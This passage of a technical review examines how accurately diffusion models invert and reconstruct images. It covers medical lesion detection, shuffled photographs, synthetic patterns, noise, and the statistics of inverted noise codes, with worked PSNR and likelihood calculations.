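| Exact inversion, any level | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Coarse anatomy can have a standard deviation far above 1 because a principal component combines thousands of pixels. Random noise removes the lesion-like pattern first because healthy scans hardly vary in that direction. However, enough noise to remove the pattern almost completely also erases most of the fine anatomy.

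Sakai, He and colleagues (2025) write in *InvAD* that strong noise corrupts normal regions and causes false alarms, while weak noise lets the model recover the anomaly too well. Bercea, Cattin and colleagues (2024) call this trade-off the noise paradox in *Denoising Diffusion Models for Anomaly Localization in Medical Images*. Inversion doesn't have this trade-off, because it preserves the lesion at every noise level.

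### Deterministic encoding with guidance

Wolleb, Bieder and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Medical Anomaly Detection*, preserve the anatomy through inversion and remove the lesion by other means. They trained a diffusion model on brain MRI slices, 5,598 without a tumour and 10,607 with one, and trained a separate classifier $C$ to recognise healthy slices at every noise level. A scan then goes through two stages:

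1. DDIM inversion takes the scan to level 500 of 1,000.
2. Deterministic sampling takes it back, but each step shifts the noise prediction towards images that the classifier considers healthy.

The shifted prediction is

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\gamma\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log C(\text{healthy}\mid x_t,t),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the guidance. At $\gamma=0$ this is an ordinary round trip that stops halfway to the noise end. Wolleb and colleagues used $\gamma=100$.

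When $\gamma$ was too small, the tumour stayed in the picture, and when it was too large, artefacts appeared, mainly at the edge of the brain. Too little noise left the model unable to remove the tumour, and too much destroyed the image. For a slice without a tumour, the output was almost identical to the input. Replacing inversion with random noise and using random sampling on the way back to an image changed the patient's basic anatomy.

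The model was trained on thousands of tumours, so the tumour that remained under weak guidance was not out-of-distribution. In the experiment, removing it took an additional signal from the classifier.

Sanchez, Kascenas and colleagues (2022), in *What is Healthy?*, use a similar scheme without a separate classifier. They train a diffusion model on slices labelled healthy or unhealthy, sometimes leaving the label out. They then invert a slice without a label and sample with the label "healthy", using classifier-free guidance to strengthen the label's effect.

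They measured success with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the marked area and the true tumour, divided by the sum of the two areas. A perfect match scores 1. On the BraTS 2021 collection of brain tumour scans, sampling with the healthy label but no guidance scored 0.200. Adding guidance raised the score to 0.520, and changing how the network receives the label and how pixel values are scaled raised it further to 0.762.

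Guidance can also damage an image when an edit is meant to change one thing and keep the rest. *RadEdit* (2023), a method for editing biomedical images, uses DDPM inversion with stored noise maps because edits based on DDIM inversion can contain artefacts and preserve the original structure less well.

### Healthy-only models given diseased scans

Sanchez and colleagues also trained a model only on tumour-free slices and ran scans through inversion and sampling with no label or guidance. This is the direct test of whether a lesion disappears because it is unfamiliar. Their expectation was that it would:

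| Method | Trained on | Best possible Dice |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion round trip | healthy slices | 0.331 |
| f-AnoGAN | healthy slices | 0.316 |
| Variational autoencoder, reconstruction | healthy slices | 0.395 |
| Simple brightness threshold | nothing | 0.667 |
| Denoising autoencoder | healthy slices | 0.758 |
| Guided diffusion model | healthy and tumour slices | 0.762 |

The diffusion round trip did far worse than marking all the bright pixels. The denoising autoencoder also learned from healthy data, but it learned to remove coarse artificial noise, so its design doesn't require it to reproduce its input. The difference between 0.331 and 0.758 therefore comes from the method, not from the absence of tumours in the training data.

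A low Dice score does not prove that the reconstruction preserved the tumour, because blurring healthy tissue can degrade an anomaly map just as much. The variational autoencoder and f-AnoGAN also scored badly, and neither has an invertible mapping. Reporting the reconstruction error separately inside and outside the tumour would test directly whether the tumour was preserved.

The healthy-only round trip scored higher than the unguided model whose training set included tumours, 0.331 against 0.200. This could mean that unfamiliar tumours are reconstructed slightly less accurately than familiar ones, but training data is not the only difference between the runs, because the second model also received the label "healthy" during sampling.

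Sanchez and colleagues took their healthy slices from patients with a tumour elsewhere in the brain. Bercea and colleagues warn that such slices may not be entirely healthy, since nobody annotates the changes that a lesion causes in its surroundings. If the healthy scans come from another hospital instead, the model may respond to the change of scanner.

Fontanella, Mair and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Generation and Anomaly Detection in Brain Images*, separated the effects of deterministic and random steps more systematically. They used a diffusion model trained on healthy samples and tried all four combinations of inversion or random noising on the way up with deterministic or random sampling on the way down:

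| Way up | Way down | Dice, brain tumours (BraTS) | Dice, white matter lesions (WMH) | KID, stroke CT (IST-3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion | deterministic | 0.498 | 0.495 | 0.117 |
| Inversion | random | 0.616 | 0.498 | 0.037 |
| Random noise | deterministic | 0.677 | 0.487 | 0.085 |
| Random noise | random | 0.581 | 0.475 | 0.039 |

KID (kernel Inception distance) is similar to FID. Here it measures how far the outputs are from real scans without a lesion, so a lower KID means the outputs are more like healthy scans.

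For tumours, the fully deterministic round trip gave the worst anomaly maps, and adding randomness in either direction improved them. For stroke patients, the fully deterministic outputs were also the least like healthy scans. Both results would be expected if the lesions survived the round trip. The WMH scores barely differed, so random noise does not help with every kind of lesion.

Even the tumour score of 0.498 probably overstates how much the deterministic version detected. Fontanella and colleagues also report an average intersection over union (IoU) of 0.489, where IoU is the overlap between the marked region and the tumour divided by the total area they cover. A slice with a Dice score of 0.5 has an IoU of 0.33, so the two averages can be this close only if nearly every slice scored close to 0 or 1. That would happen if a blank map counted as perfect on a tumour-free slice. About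 40% of the BraTS slices they used are tumour-free, so under that rule a method that never marked anything would score about 0.40.

The proposed method, Dif-fuse, first uses a classifier-based map to estimate where the lesion is. After inversion, it repaints that area with random sampling and restores the rest with deterministic sampling, combining the two at every step. This raised the Dice score to 0.699 for tumours and 0.569 for white matter lesions. With 250 noising steps the lesion did not disappear completely, 500 worked best, and 750 could introduce artefacts.

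*Do Not Let the Prior Heal the Anomaly* (2026) compares deterministic and stochastic versions of its method for lesion detection in MRI images built from incomplete measurements. With 32 measured lines, the deterministic version averaged 2 to 10.5 points higher on five of six percentage measures. Unlike a round trip, this task requires the model to supply missing data, so it could replace a lesion with healthy tissue even without random noise. The aim here is to preserve the lesion, whereas Fontanella and colleagues need to remove it.

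Some newer detectors avoid reconstruction, a shift that *OpenMAP-HIE* (2026) describes in its review of earlier work. Sakai and colleagues invert the image in only three steps and look for anomalies in the noise code. They argue that accurate reconstruction is unnecessary because an anomaly should still produce an improbable code. Their method uses features from an image classifier instead of pixels, and they test it on six medical datasets as well as industrial photographs. If a lesion reappears in the reconstruction, the code must contain information about it, so the code is a reasonable place to look for lesions.

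### Photograph-trained models given scans

For Stable Diffusion, several groups have tested the autoencoder on scans without changing it. *Adapting Pretrained Vision-Language Foundational Models to Medical Imaging Domains* (2022) tested version 1.4 on chest X-rays from two collections, and *SD-FSMIS* (2026) tested a Stable Diffusion autoencoder on abdominal scans. Neither set of scores includes inversion or sampling:

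| Scans | PSNR | SSIM | Root-mean-square error, in levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR | 35.1 dB | 0.93 | about 4.5 |
| Chest X-rays, CheXpert | 31.5 dB | 0.85 | about 7 |
| Abdominal MRI | 34.2 dB | 0.91 | about 5 |
| Abdominal CT | 27.5 dB | 0.82 | about 11 |

*UniMedVL* (2025) reports competitive reconstructions of eight kinds of medical image, including histology and ultrasound, using the autoencoder from FLUX, a newer image generator. This autoencoder also had no medical fine-tuning.

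No PSNR or SSIM was found for inverting and reconstructing a scan with Stable Diffusion or an unchanged ImageNet model, although such measurements may exist. The autoencoder scores are not a substitute, because they leave out the error from inversion and sampling. If that error were seven brightness levels and independent of the autoencoder's 4.5 levels for MIMIC-CXR, the total would be about 8.3 levels, and the PSNR would fall from 35.1 to 29.7 dB. The table also doesn't show whether inversion and sampling add more error for X-rays than for photographs.

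Invertibility cannot explain the autoencoder results, because a greyscale X-ray of 512 by 512 pixels contains 16 times as many numbers as its latent array. The autoencoder must therefore use regularities that X-rays share with photographs.

Those regularities may be very simple. *MedVAE* (2025) includes a baseline that shrinks a scan and enlarges it again with bicubic interpolation, a standard smoothing formula that requires no training. This baseline scored 36.2 dB on head CTs, with a multi-scale SSIM of 0.996, and 26.4 dB on knee MRIs. High scores can therefore come from smooth tissue and plain backgrounds, and scores vary greatly with the type of scan.

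Good reconstruction also does not mean that the model can generate scans. When *Medical diffusion on a budget* (2023) prompted an unmodified Stable Diffusion model for a prostate MRI, the outputs looked vaguely medical but did not meaningfully resemble prostate scans. Similarly, *DM4CT* (2026) found that an autoencoder trained on natural images preserved fine CT detail when it only had to encode and decode, but failed when used for conditional generation and for reconstructing CT images from measurements.

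However, some knowledge learned from photographs transfers to scans. Glaszner and Zach (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, used diffusion models trained on natural images to reconstruct MRI and CT images from measurements. In out-of-distribution cases, these models did better than models trained on medical images. Like restoring a low-resolution picture, this task depends on what the model has learned.

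### How a high score can hide a lost lesion

Suppose a lesion covers 0.1% of a scan's pixels, and the reconstruction is wrong by 0.3 there, on a scale from 0 to 1, and perfect everywhere else. The error for the whole image is

$$\mathrm{MSE}=0.001\times0.3^2=0.00009,$$

which gives a PSNR of about 40 dB. In a 512×512 scan, the lesion would be a patch of about 16 by 16 pixels. If it was 0.3 brighter than the surrounding tissue, this error is enough to make it disappear completely.

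Adding the same loss to an otherwise typical MIMIC-CXR reconstruction would lower its PSNR from 35.1 to about 34.0 dB. The standard deviation between X-rays in that experiment was 1.6 dB, so the drop would not stand out from the normal variation.

SSIM is hardly more sensitive. With a window of 11 by 11 pixels, only about 0.26% of the windows overlap the lesion. Even if all of these scored 0, the average SSIM would fall by less than 0.003.

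An anomaly detector that removes the lesion and a round trip that preserves it can have nearly the same whole-image score. The difference is clear within the lesion, where an error of 0.3 corresponds to a PSNR of 10.5 dB.

Such errors occur in practice. *Diffusion Probabilistic Models beat GANs on Medical Images* (2022) reports high scores for its autoencoder, but a side-by-side comparison showed small changes to the veins in eye images, shifted colours in tissue slides and blurred lettering on chest X-rays.

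Lesion-detection scores can have the same weakness. Bercea and colleagues note that common pixel-based metrics may be poorly suited to small anomalies, and that pixel differences can miss subtle disease because it changes brightness only slightly. Sakai and colleagues found that a likelihood score for the whole noise code missed small anomalies, so they compare the highest and lowest values across the image. *Do Not Let the Prior Heal the Anomaly* reports sensitivity by tumour size, so results on large tumours don't hide failures on small ones. A round-trip experiment could similarly report the error inside each annotated lesion alongside the PSNR of the whole scan.

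## Reconstructions of shuffled images, synthetic patterns and pure noise

Images of galaxies and X-rays look nothing like dog faces, but their neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, as in ordinary photographs. Shuffling small pieces of a photograph breaks this continuity at the edge of every piece, a fine checkerboard alternates between opposite values from one pixel to the next, and white noise has no continuity. Such images come closest to testing whether a diffusion model can reconstruct any image. Claims that it can are common, but few people have published measurements to support them.

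### A church cut into patches

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, study concept erasure, in which developers edit a model's weights so that text prompts no longer produce a given subject. They ask whether the edited model still has a probable noise code for pictures of that subject. To probe the limits of their method, they took a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 edited to suppress churches and a photograph of a church, and did the following:

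1. They cut the photograph into patches of 8 by 8 (presumably pixels) and shuffled them.
2. They inverted the shuffled image and sampled from the resulting code. Their standard inversion method was ReNoise, with 50 steps and five refinements per step.
3. They moved the patches of the reconstruction back to their original places.

The reconstruction scored only 15 dB, an error of about 45 brightness levels. The 2024 text is unclear about what was compared, because it gives the reconstruction itself as the reference. In the corrected conference version, *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2025), the 15 dB measures the reconstruction against the shuffled image. Moving patches does not change any pixel values, so the reassembled church must also score 15 dB against the original photograph.

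Rusanovsky and colleagues write that diffusion models may generalise well even to such pixelated images, "successfully inverting them despite their atypical structure", but they also call the reconstruction quality low. Their other scores are mixed too. The reassembled picture's CLIP similarity to the word "church" was 0.291, only 10% below the original's 0.325, but a classifier's score for "church" fell from 0.99 to about 0.0001. The church evidently survived in some form, but a reconstruction at 15 dB is far from near-perfect.

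The reconstruction of the same photograph, unshuffled, scored 26.3 dB, an error of about 12 levels. Church photographs averaged 28.7 dB, and the edited models scored almost exactly the same as the original model, so the suppression of churches probably does not explain the poor result.

A method that compressed each patch separately would reconstruct both versions of the photograph equally well. If the other settings were the same, the 11 dB loss must come from parts of the system that combine information across patches. The autoencoder and the noise predictor both do this, and both were trained on images in which adjacent patches usually match. The result therefore counts against premise 3, that accuracy depends little on familiarity, for the complete system.

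The autoencoder could account for much of the loss. It reduces each side of the image eightfold, so an 8×8 patch covers about the same area as one position in the latent array. In each patch, 28 of the 64 pixels lie along the border, so about 44% of the image's pixels are next to an artificial edge.

Khan, Reynaud and Kainz (2024), in *Noise Crystallization and Liquid Noise*, tested a milder rearrangement than shuffling on the Stable Diffusion autoencoder. They shifted a photograph's latent array sideways or vertically, wrapping it around at the edges, and the decoder still produced a picture of the resulting nonsensical scene. They conclude that local content affects the autoencoder more than global content. Shuffling small patches disturbs local content as well as global content.

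The prompt is another possible cause. Rusanovsky and colleagues used each image's caption during inversion, and a caption describing a church would not fit the shuffled version. Running the shuffled image through the autoencoder alone, and then through the full round trip with an empty prompt, would separate these causes.

### How improbable the code of the shuffled church is

Besides the reconstruction error, Rusanovsky and colleagues measured how probable each code would be as a random draw of Gaussian noise. They used the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which for a code $z$ with $D$ entries is

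$$\mathrm{NLL}(z)=\frac D2\ln(2\pi)+\frac12\lVert z\rVert^2 .$$

A lower value means a more probable code. For the 16,384 entries of a Stable Diffusion code, the first term is a constant, 15,056. For fresh Gaussian codes, the second term's mean and variance are both $D/2$, or 8,192. Their NLL is therefore about 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 90.

The original church's code had an NLL of 23.05K (thousand), and shuffling raised it to 23.89K:

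| Code | NLL | Standard deviations from the Gaussian mean | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Gaussian code | 23.25K | 0 | 128 |
| Original church | 23.05K | 2 below | 126 |
| Shuffled church | 23.89K | 7 above | 133 |

A random draw would practically never land seven standard deviations out, although the code is only about 4% longer than a typical one.

This likelihood depends only on the norm, so the all-zeros array has the lowest NLL, about 15,000. When Rusanovsky and colleagues sampled from it with the prompt "cat", the picture was poor. They therefore compare each NLL with the range for Gaussian codes instead of assuming that a lower value is better.

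### An image generated from an extreme code

The supplement to *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* describes a second test, which started from a code instead of a photograph. Rusanovsky and colleagues chose a code with an NLL of about 80 million and generated an image from it. The formula gives this code a norm of about 12,650, roughly 99 times the typical norm. They then inverted the image and recovered a code with an NLL of about 24K, close to that of the shuffled church. The recovered code produced a similar image, at 19.64 dB, which is an error of about 27 brightness levels.

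Exact inversion of the sampler's output would have recovered the extreme code, because an exact flow cannot map two codes to the same endpoint. The recovered code was about 95 times shorter, so the round trip produced a roughly similar picture from a quite different code.

The autoencoder may again be responsible. Sampling from a code this long probably produces a latent array far outside the decoder's normal input. The decoder's output is then clipped to the valid pixel range, and encoding the clipped image may not restore the original array. Inversion would then have started from a different array than the one sampling produced.

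### Whether likelihood and error make a good test together

Rusanovsky and colleagues acknowledge that inversion may seem too powerful to show what a model has retained, since it can find a code even for a scrambled picture. They answer that their two measurements, the likelihood of the code and the reconstruction error, still give coherent results. The shuffled church had a less probable code and a worse reconstruction than the original. The generated image had a fairly ordinary code, but the reconstruction error showed that this code did not quite reproduce the image. They point out that when a reconstruction differs from its target, the likelihood describes the reconstruction instead. Only a probable code with an accurate reconstruction would count as evidence that the model retains the image.

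*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) also combines reconstruction error with a typicality penalty, using normalizing flows to detect unfamiliar images. Xiang and colleagues' results with an untrained network give some further support for this combination. They recovered coarse structure from the network, but the norm fell far below the value expected for noised images, so checking the norm would have revealed the problem.

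However, a network can pass both tests without having learned anything. Suppose the network described earlier, which always predicts the same fixed Gaussian array, replaced Stable Diffusion's noise predictor. It would give any picture a probable code and reconstruct it as accurately as the autoencoder allows. The combined test excludes some networks that have learned nothing, but a pass does not show that the model contains knowledge of the image.

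The norm also does not measure structure within a code, such as correlations between neighbouring entries. *There and Back Again* finds that these correlations are much stronger in codes from DDIM inversion than in fresh noise.

A failed test is also hard to interpret, because the score depends heavily on the inversion settings. With ten refinements per step instead of five, the PSNR of the unshuffled church's reconstruction fell from 26.3 dB to 16.9 dB, barely better than that of the shuffled one. More refinements also sharply lowered the NLL of the codes, so a familiar photograph would have a probable code but a poor reconstruction, even though the model had not changed. Rusanovsky and colleagues chose five refinements because that setting kept the PSNR high, which is reasonable for photographs but does not show that five is right for a shuffled image.

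The shuffled church and the generated image are also single examples. A stronger test would repeat the procedure on many shuffled photographs, with patches of several sizes, and measure how the error grows as the patches shrink. With one-pixel patches, the photograph becomes noise with the same colours.

### Checkerboards, gradients and flat colours

We found no published PSNR for a diffusion round trip of a checkerboard, a gradient or a flat colour, for either pixel-space or latent models. Such figures may well exist, since these patterns are easy to generate and test. Related measurements and the Gaussian model suggest what to expect.

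A latent model's autoencoder should reconstruct smooth patterns easily because they contain little information. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) measured this effect in a variational autoencoder, the same general type that Stable Diffusion uses, with no diffusion model attached. It reconstructed clean images at 27.6 dB and strongly blurred ones at 37.0 dB, or errors of about 11 and 4 brightness levels. The blurred images were meant to be the anomalies, so a smooth unfamiliar image can have a lower reconstruction error than a detailed familiar one.

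The same ordering appears among the photographs that Rusanovsky and colleagues reconstructed with the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Subject | Average PSNR |
|---|---|
| Paintings by Van Gogh | 27.6 dB |
| Churches | 28.7 dB |
| Garbage trucks | 29.0 dB |
| Tench (a fish) | 31.4 dB |
| Parachutes | 32.5 dB |

They attribute the low scores to brushstrokes and brickwork, and the high score for parachutes to large areas of similar colour. All of these subjects are common on the web, so familiarity is unlikely to explain the order of the scores.

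Images that are easy to compress do not always invert well. ReNoise can turn pictures with large white areas completely black, and flat regions also leave visible traces in noise codes, which the next section covers.

A checkerboard with squares one pixel wide is harder for the autoencoder. A short formula describes the pattern, but the autoencoder can use this regularity only if it learned to do so in training. Khan and colleagues found that a simple linear formula could approximate the colours of a decoded picture from the four latent numbers at each position, and they infer that the decoder mostly does upscaling. The average colour of a one-pixel checkerboard is the same grey everywhere, so the four numbers can preserve the pattern only through information other than average colour.

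In pixel space, the autoencoder is absent and the main concern is the size of the steps. Suppose that the training images have a standard deviation of 0.05 along every fine-detail component, with pixels from −1 to 1, and that inversion and sampling use steps of 0.01 in $\sigma$. By the Gaussian model, a full round trip then loses about 15% of any deviation along those components:

| Image | Typical deviation per pixel | PSNR in the model |
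|---|---|---|
| Fine texture like that of the training images | 0.05 | 49 dB |
| Uniform noise | 0.58 | 27 dB |
| Black-and-white checkerboard, one-pixel squares | 1 | 23 dB |

A percentage loss that is invisible in a faint texture is obvious in a high-contrast pattern. A flat colour should do much better because it lies along a component in which photographs vary greatly, and so loses almost nothing. Halving the steps raises all three scores by nearly 6 dB.

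Real noise predictors may depart from this model. At a low noise level, the training images contain only faint grain, and the network learns to estimate that grain with an output variance near 1. Static with ten or more times the expected contrast is far outside this training. The Gaussian formula would give a very large output for such an image, while a real network might give a much smaller one. The error could be lower or higher than the model predicts, depending on how the output changes from one step to the next.

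### Noise images in normalizing flows

Published round trips of pure noise through diffusion models seem to be as rare as those of test patterns. The nearest measurements come from normalizing flows. According to *Invertible generative models for inverse problems* (2019), invertible networks have no representation error and can therefore recover any image, including one far from the training data. Behrmann and colleagues tested how well this holds in practice with two flows trained on CIFAR-10, Glow and a Residual Flow. Each layer of the Residual Flow adds a correction small enough to guarantee a stable inverse.

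They used 10,000 images from each unfamiliar collection, including three kinds of noise. In "Rademacher" noise, each value is one of two extremes, chosen at random:

| Test images | Glow, share with infinite error | Glow, mean error of the rest | Residual Flow, mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0.000063 | 0.029 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0% | 0.000055 | 0.073 |
| Places | 24.9% | 0.099 | 0.029 |
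| Textures | 37.0% | 0.078 | 0.020 |
| tinyImageNet | 38.9% | 0.16 | 0.035 |
| Uniform noise | 100% | none left | 0.017 |
| Gaussian noise | 100% | none left | 0.0072 |
| Rademacher noise | 100% | none left | 0.0019 |

The errors are Euclidean distances. If they are measured over the whole image and pixels run from 0 to 1, an error of 0.029 spread over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image is about an eighth of one brightness level per value. The Residual Flow's reconstructions of noise would then be near-perfect, and better than its reconstructions of its training images.

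Glow failed on every noise image, while the Residual Flow succeeded. Both networks had the same training data and neither was trained to model noise, so knowledge of noise cannot explain the difference. The stability of the inverse explains it much better. Glow's inverse can divide by very small numbers, which magnifies errors, whereas the Residual Flow limits how much its inverse can magnify an error.

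Glow's failures also show no obvious relation to how unfamiliar the images are. It reconstructed house numbers slightly more accurately than CIFAR-10 images but failed on more than a third of tinyImageNet, a set of ordinary photographs. A detector that used the Residual Flow's reconstruction error alone, without the typicality penalty, would wrongly score noise as more familiar than images from the training domain.

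Behrmann and colleagues also report a "2D checkerboard" experiment. Its data are points in a plane, scattered over the dark squares of a checkerboard, not images of checkerboards. Two Glow-like networks became unstable outside the region of the training points, while a Residual Flow stayed stable both inside and outside it.

These results only partly carry over to diffusion. The probability-flow ODE also has a stable inverse when its Lipschitz constant is moderate, but a DDIM round trip adds step-size errors that an algebraically invertible network does not have. The experiment shows that an invertible generator can reconstruct pure noise without having learned anything about it. Whether a particular diffusion model does so at 50 or 1,000 steps still has to be measured.

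### Why a latent model cannot return white noise

Stable Diffusion v1 encodes the 786,432 pixel values of a 512×512 image as 16,384 latent values, a 48-fold reduction. The ratio is the same at other sizes. *Where Flow Matching Leaks* (2026) gives a reduction from 196,608 values to 4,096 at 256×256. In white noise, every value is independent of the others, so the decoder cannot fill in what the encoder leaves out.

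A linear autoencoder makes the loss easy to calculate. With $n$ pixel values and $m$ latent numbers, all its reconstructions lie in a space of at most $m$ dimensions, apart from a constant shift. The best it can do is to project the image onto that space. White noise with variance $s^2$ per pixel spreads its variance evenly over all $n$ dimensions, so the projection keeps a share of $m/n$ and loses the rest:

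$$\mathrm{MSE}=s^2\left(1-\frac mn\right)=\frac{47}{48}\,s^2 .$$

Uniform noise between 0 and 1 has a variance of $1/12$, so the MSE is at least 0.082 and the PSNR is at most about 10.9 dB. A flat grey image has a PSNR of 10.8 dB, so using all 16,384 numbers improves on it by less than 0.1 dB.

Other kinds of noise have different caps because the PSNR depends on their contrast:

| Noise around mid-grey | Flat grey image | Best linear autoencoder |
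|---|---|---|
| Random black and white values | 6.0 dB | 6.1 dB |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 10.8 dB | 10.9 dB |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.1 | 20.0 dB | 20.1 dB |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.05 | 26.0 dB | 26.1 dB |

A reconstruction of faint noise can thus lose almost the whole pattern and still reach 26 dB, about the same as the reconstruction of the unshuffled church. A PSNR for a noise image means little unless the PSNR of a flat grey image is reported with it.

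The linear calculation is an illustration, because real autoencoders are nonlinear. In principle, a nonlinear encoder could store several pixel values in different digits of the same latent number. But computers store each number with limited precision, and this gives a bound for any encoder and decoder. If the latent array can hold $R$ bits per pixel value, Shannon's rate–distortion theory implies that the average error for uniform noise satisfies

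$$\mathrm{MSE}\;\ge\;\frac{2^{-2R}}{2\pi e}.$$

At 32 bits each, the 16,384 latent numbers hold 524,288 bits, or two-thirds of a bit per pixel value, so the MSE is at least 0.023 and the PSNR at most about 16.3 dB. To get near this limit, the decoder would have to turn the last binary digit of every latent number into visible detail, which training on photographs doesn't encourage.

A trained decoder's output for a noise image may score worse than flat grey. The decoder's adversarial loss rewards realistic local texture, so it may replace the original noise with different noise that looks similar. Two unrelated images of uniform noise have a PSNR of only about 8 dB, although a viewer could hardly tell them apart. Side-by-side pictures therefore provide almost no evidence that a model has reconstructed noise.

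Khan and colleagues tested noise in the opposite direction. They started with a random latent array, decoded it to an image, encoded that image again and repeated the cycle. The image has 48 times as many values as the array, which is ample room to store the noise, but the colours still changed visibly on the first pass, more than they did for photographs. Khan and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder's training barely covered this part of the latent space, because the training set contains no noise. They also found that decoding and re-encoding partly denoised arrays changed the mean, standard deviation and tails of their values.

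All these losses arise in the autoencoder, not the sampler. An experimenter could test the sampler on noise by bypassing the autoencoder. They would start with a random latent array in place of an encoded photograph, invert it, run the sampler forward again, and compare the result with the original array.

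## What the noise codes of unfamiliar images look like

Inverting an image and regenerating it can return the image almost exactly even when the noise code looks nothing like Gaussian noise. For example, if a network always predicts zero noise, the code is a faint copy of the picture. Trained networks can show a milder form of this. When Zeng and colleagues inverted generated portraits with AIDI, a fixed-point method, the reconstructions were off by roughly one brightness level or less, but the codes were barely closer than an array of zeros to the noise that had produced the portraits.

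Reconstruction error is a weak sign of whether an image is familiar, and the noise code might be a better one. With an ideal network and an exact flow, the codes of the training images together follow a Gaussian distribution, so an atypical code would suggest an unfamiliar image. Whether this works in practice depends on what the codes of familiar images look like.

### Four tests of a typical code

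The simplest test is whether the norm is close to $\sqrt D$, which is 128 for a Stable Diffusion code.

The likelihood under the Gaussian adds no information to the norm, and it is easy to misread. The density of the zero vector is greater than that of a typical code by a factor of about $e^{D/2}$, or $e^{8192}$ here. But the chance of drawing a code at distance $r$ from the centre also depends on how much space there is at that distance, and is proportional to

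$$r^{D-1}\,e^{-r^2/2}.$$

The probability density of a random $D$-dimensional code's norm $r$ is zero at $r=0$ and peaks at $r=\sqrt{D-1}$, which is about 128. The chance that a random code has at most half the typical norm is below one in $10^{2263}$.

Neither test accounts for how the values are arranged. Sorting the entries of a Gaussian code from lowest to highest and filling the array row by row produces a smooth gradient with the same norm, likelihood and histogram. The correlation between neighbouring values distinguishes the two, because it is close to 1 in the gradient and close to 0 in Gaussian noise.

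Interpolation tests how the sampler responds to a code. The usual method mixes two codes $z_1$ and $z_2$, separated by an angle $\theta$, along an arc:

$$z^{(m)}=\frac{\sin((1-m)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,z_1+\frac{\sin(m\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,z_2 ,$$

where $m$ runs from 0 to 1. Two independent Gaussian codes are almost perpendicular, so the squares of the two weights add up to nearly 1 and the mixture again has Gaussian statistics. Sampling from it should give an image as good as one from fresh noise. If mixtures of inverted codes give worse images, the codes are atypical in a way that matters to the sampler, even if their norms look right.

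### Correlated codes from familiar images

*There and Back Again* applies such tests to seven models, using images that the models generated. These images are as familiar as possible, and their starting noise is known. An exact inversion of the sampler would recover that noise, so any difference from it is inversion error.

The correlation score is the average of the 20 strongest correlations between positions within 8×8 patches. Fresh noise scores about 0.04 instead of 0 because the strongest of thousands of estimated correlations are never exactly zero. The table also gives the mean absolute difference between the code and the true starting noise, separately for flat regions, such as sky or plain walls, and for the rest of the image. A code of all zeros would have an error of 0.80. ADM is a family of pixel-space models, and DiT is a latent diffusion model built on a transformer.

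| Model | Works on | Training images | Correlation in codes | Error, flat regions | Error, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM, 32×32 | pixels | CIFAR-10 | 0.382 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| ADM, 64×64 | pixels | ImageNet | 0.126 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| ADM, 256×256 | pixels | ImageNet | 0.161 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| DeepFloyd IF | pixels | captioned web images | 0.498 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Latent diffusion | latent arrays | CelebA faces | 0.045 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
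| DiT | latent arrays | ImageNet | 0.103 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | latent arrays | not stated | 0.155 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

With 100 steps, every model's codes were more correlated than noise, although the face model's were only barely so. The errors were larger in flat regions for all seven models.

The codes also varied less in flat regions. For DeepFloyd IF, their standard deviation was 0.46 there and 0.72 elsewhere, compared with 1 for true noise. These figures are best read as relative, because the face model's reported standard deviation of 0.59 outside flat regions is hard to reconcile with an average error of only 0.03.

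FLUX, a flow-matching model, showed a similar but weaker pattern, with a correlation of 0.27 in its codes and 0.14 in noise.

### The first inversion steps

To locate the error, *There and Back Again* started each of 50 inversion steps from the correct array saved during sampling, so earlier mistakes could not carry over. Averaged over 4,000 images, the first five steps produced about 60% of the total error in flat regions for both the 64×64 ADM and DiT. In the remaining 45 steps, ADM's error was almost the same in flat and detailed regions.

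The Gaussian model suggests why. Take a fine-detail component along which the training images have a standard deviation of 0.01, and let the last sampling step go from $\sigma=0.05$ to the clean image, roughly as in a 100-step run. Before that step, the array typically deviates by 0.05 along the component, almost all of it noise. The step multiplies the deviation by

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\sigma^2}\approx0.04 ,$$

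so inversion has to enlarge it 26-fold to get back. In the version of DDIM inversion that the experiment used, the first step instead multiplies it by

$$1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda+\sigma^2},$$

which can never exceed 2. The code ends up with only about 8% of the variation it should have along this component.

Smaller steps help with some components but not others. If the first step goes only to $\sigma=0.01$, as in a 1,000-step run, the same component keeps 75% of its variation, but a component with a standard deviation of 0.002 still keeps only 8%. Unlike this model, a real network can adapt to the picture. It may treat almost all fine variation in a clear sky as noise, but less of it in a patch of grass, so the sky would behave like a very narrow component and the grass like a wider one.

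The measured correlations also fall slowly as the number of steps rises:

| Steps | ADM, 64×64 | DiT | DeepFloyd IF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.416 | 0.297 | 0.783 |
| 100 | 0.133 | 0.106 | 0.500 |
| 1,000 | 0.095 | 0.065 | 0.249 |
| Fresh noise | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.039 |

Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 removed only 40% to 60% of the excess over fresh noise. If the excess were proportional to the step size, it would have fallen by 90%. Error maps at 1,000 steps still show the largest errors in flat regions.

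*There and Back Again* tried to match each of 2,000 images from the 64×64 ADM to its starting noise by choosing the nearest noise in Euclidean distance. With 100 steps, this gave the correct match for every image. When the paper used inverted codes instead, the nearest code was the image's own for only 8.6% of images with 100 steps and 1.7% with 1,000. The paper's explanation is that inversion pulls some codes towards zero, and a code with a small norm is close to almost every image.

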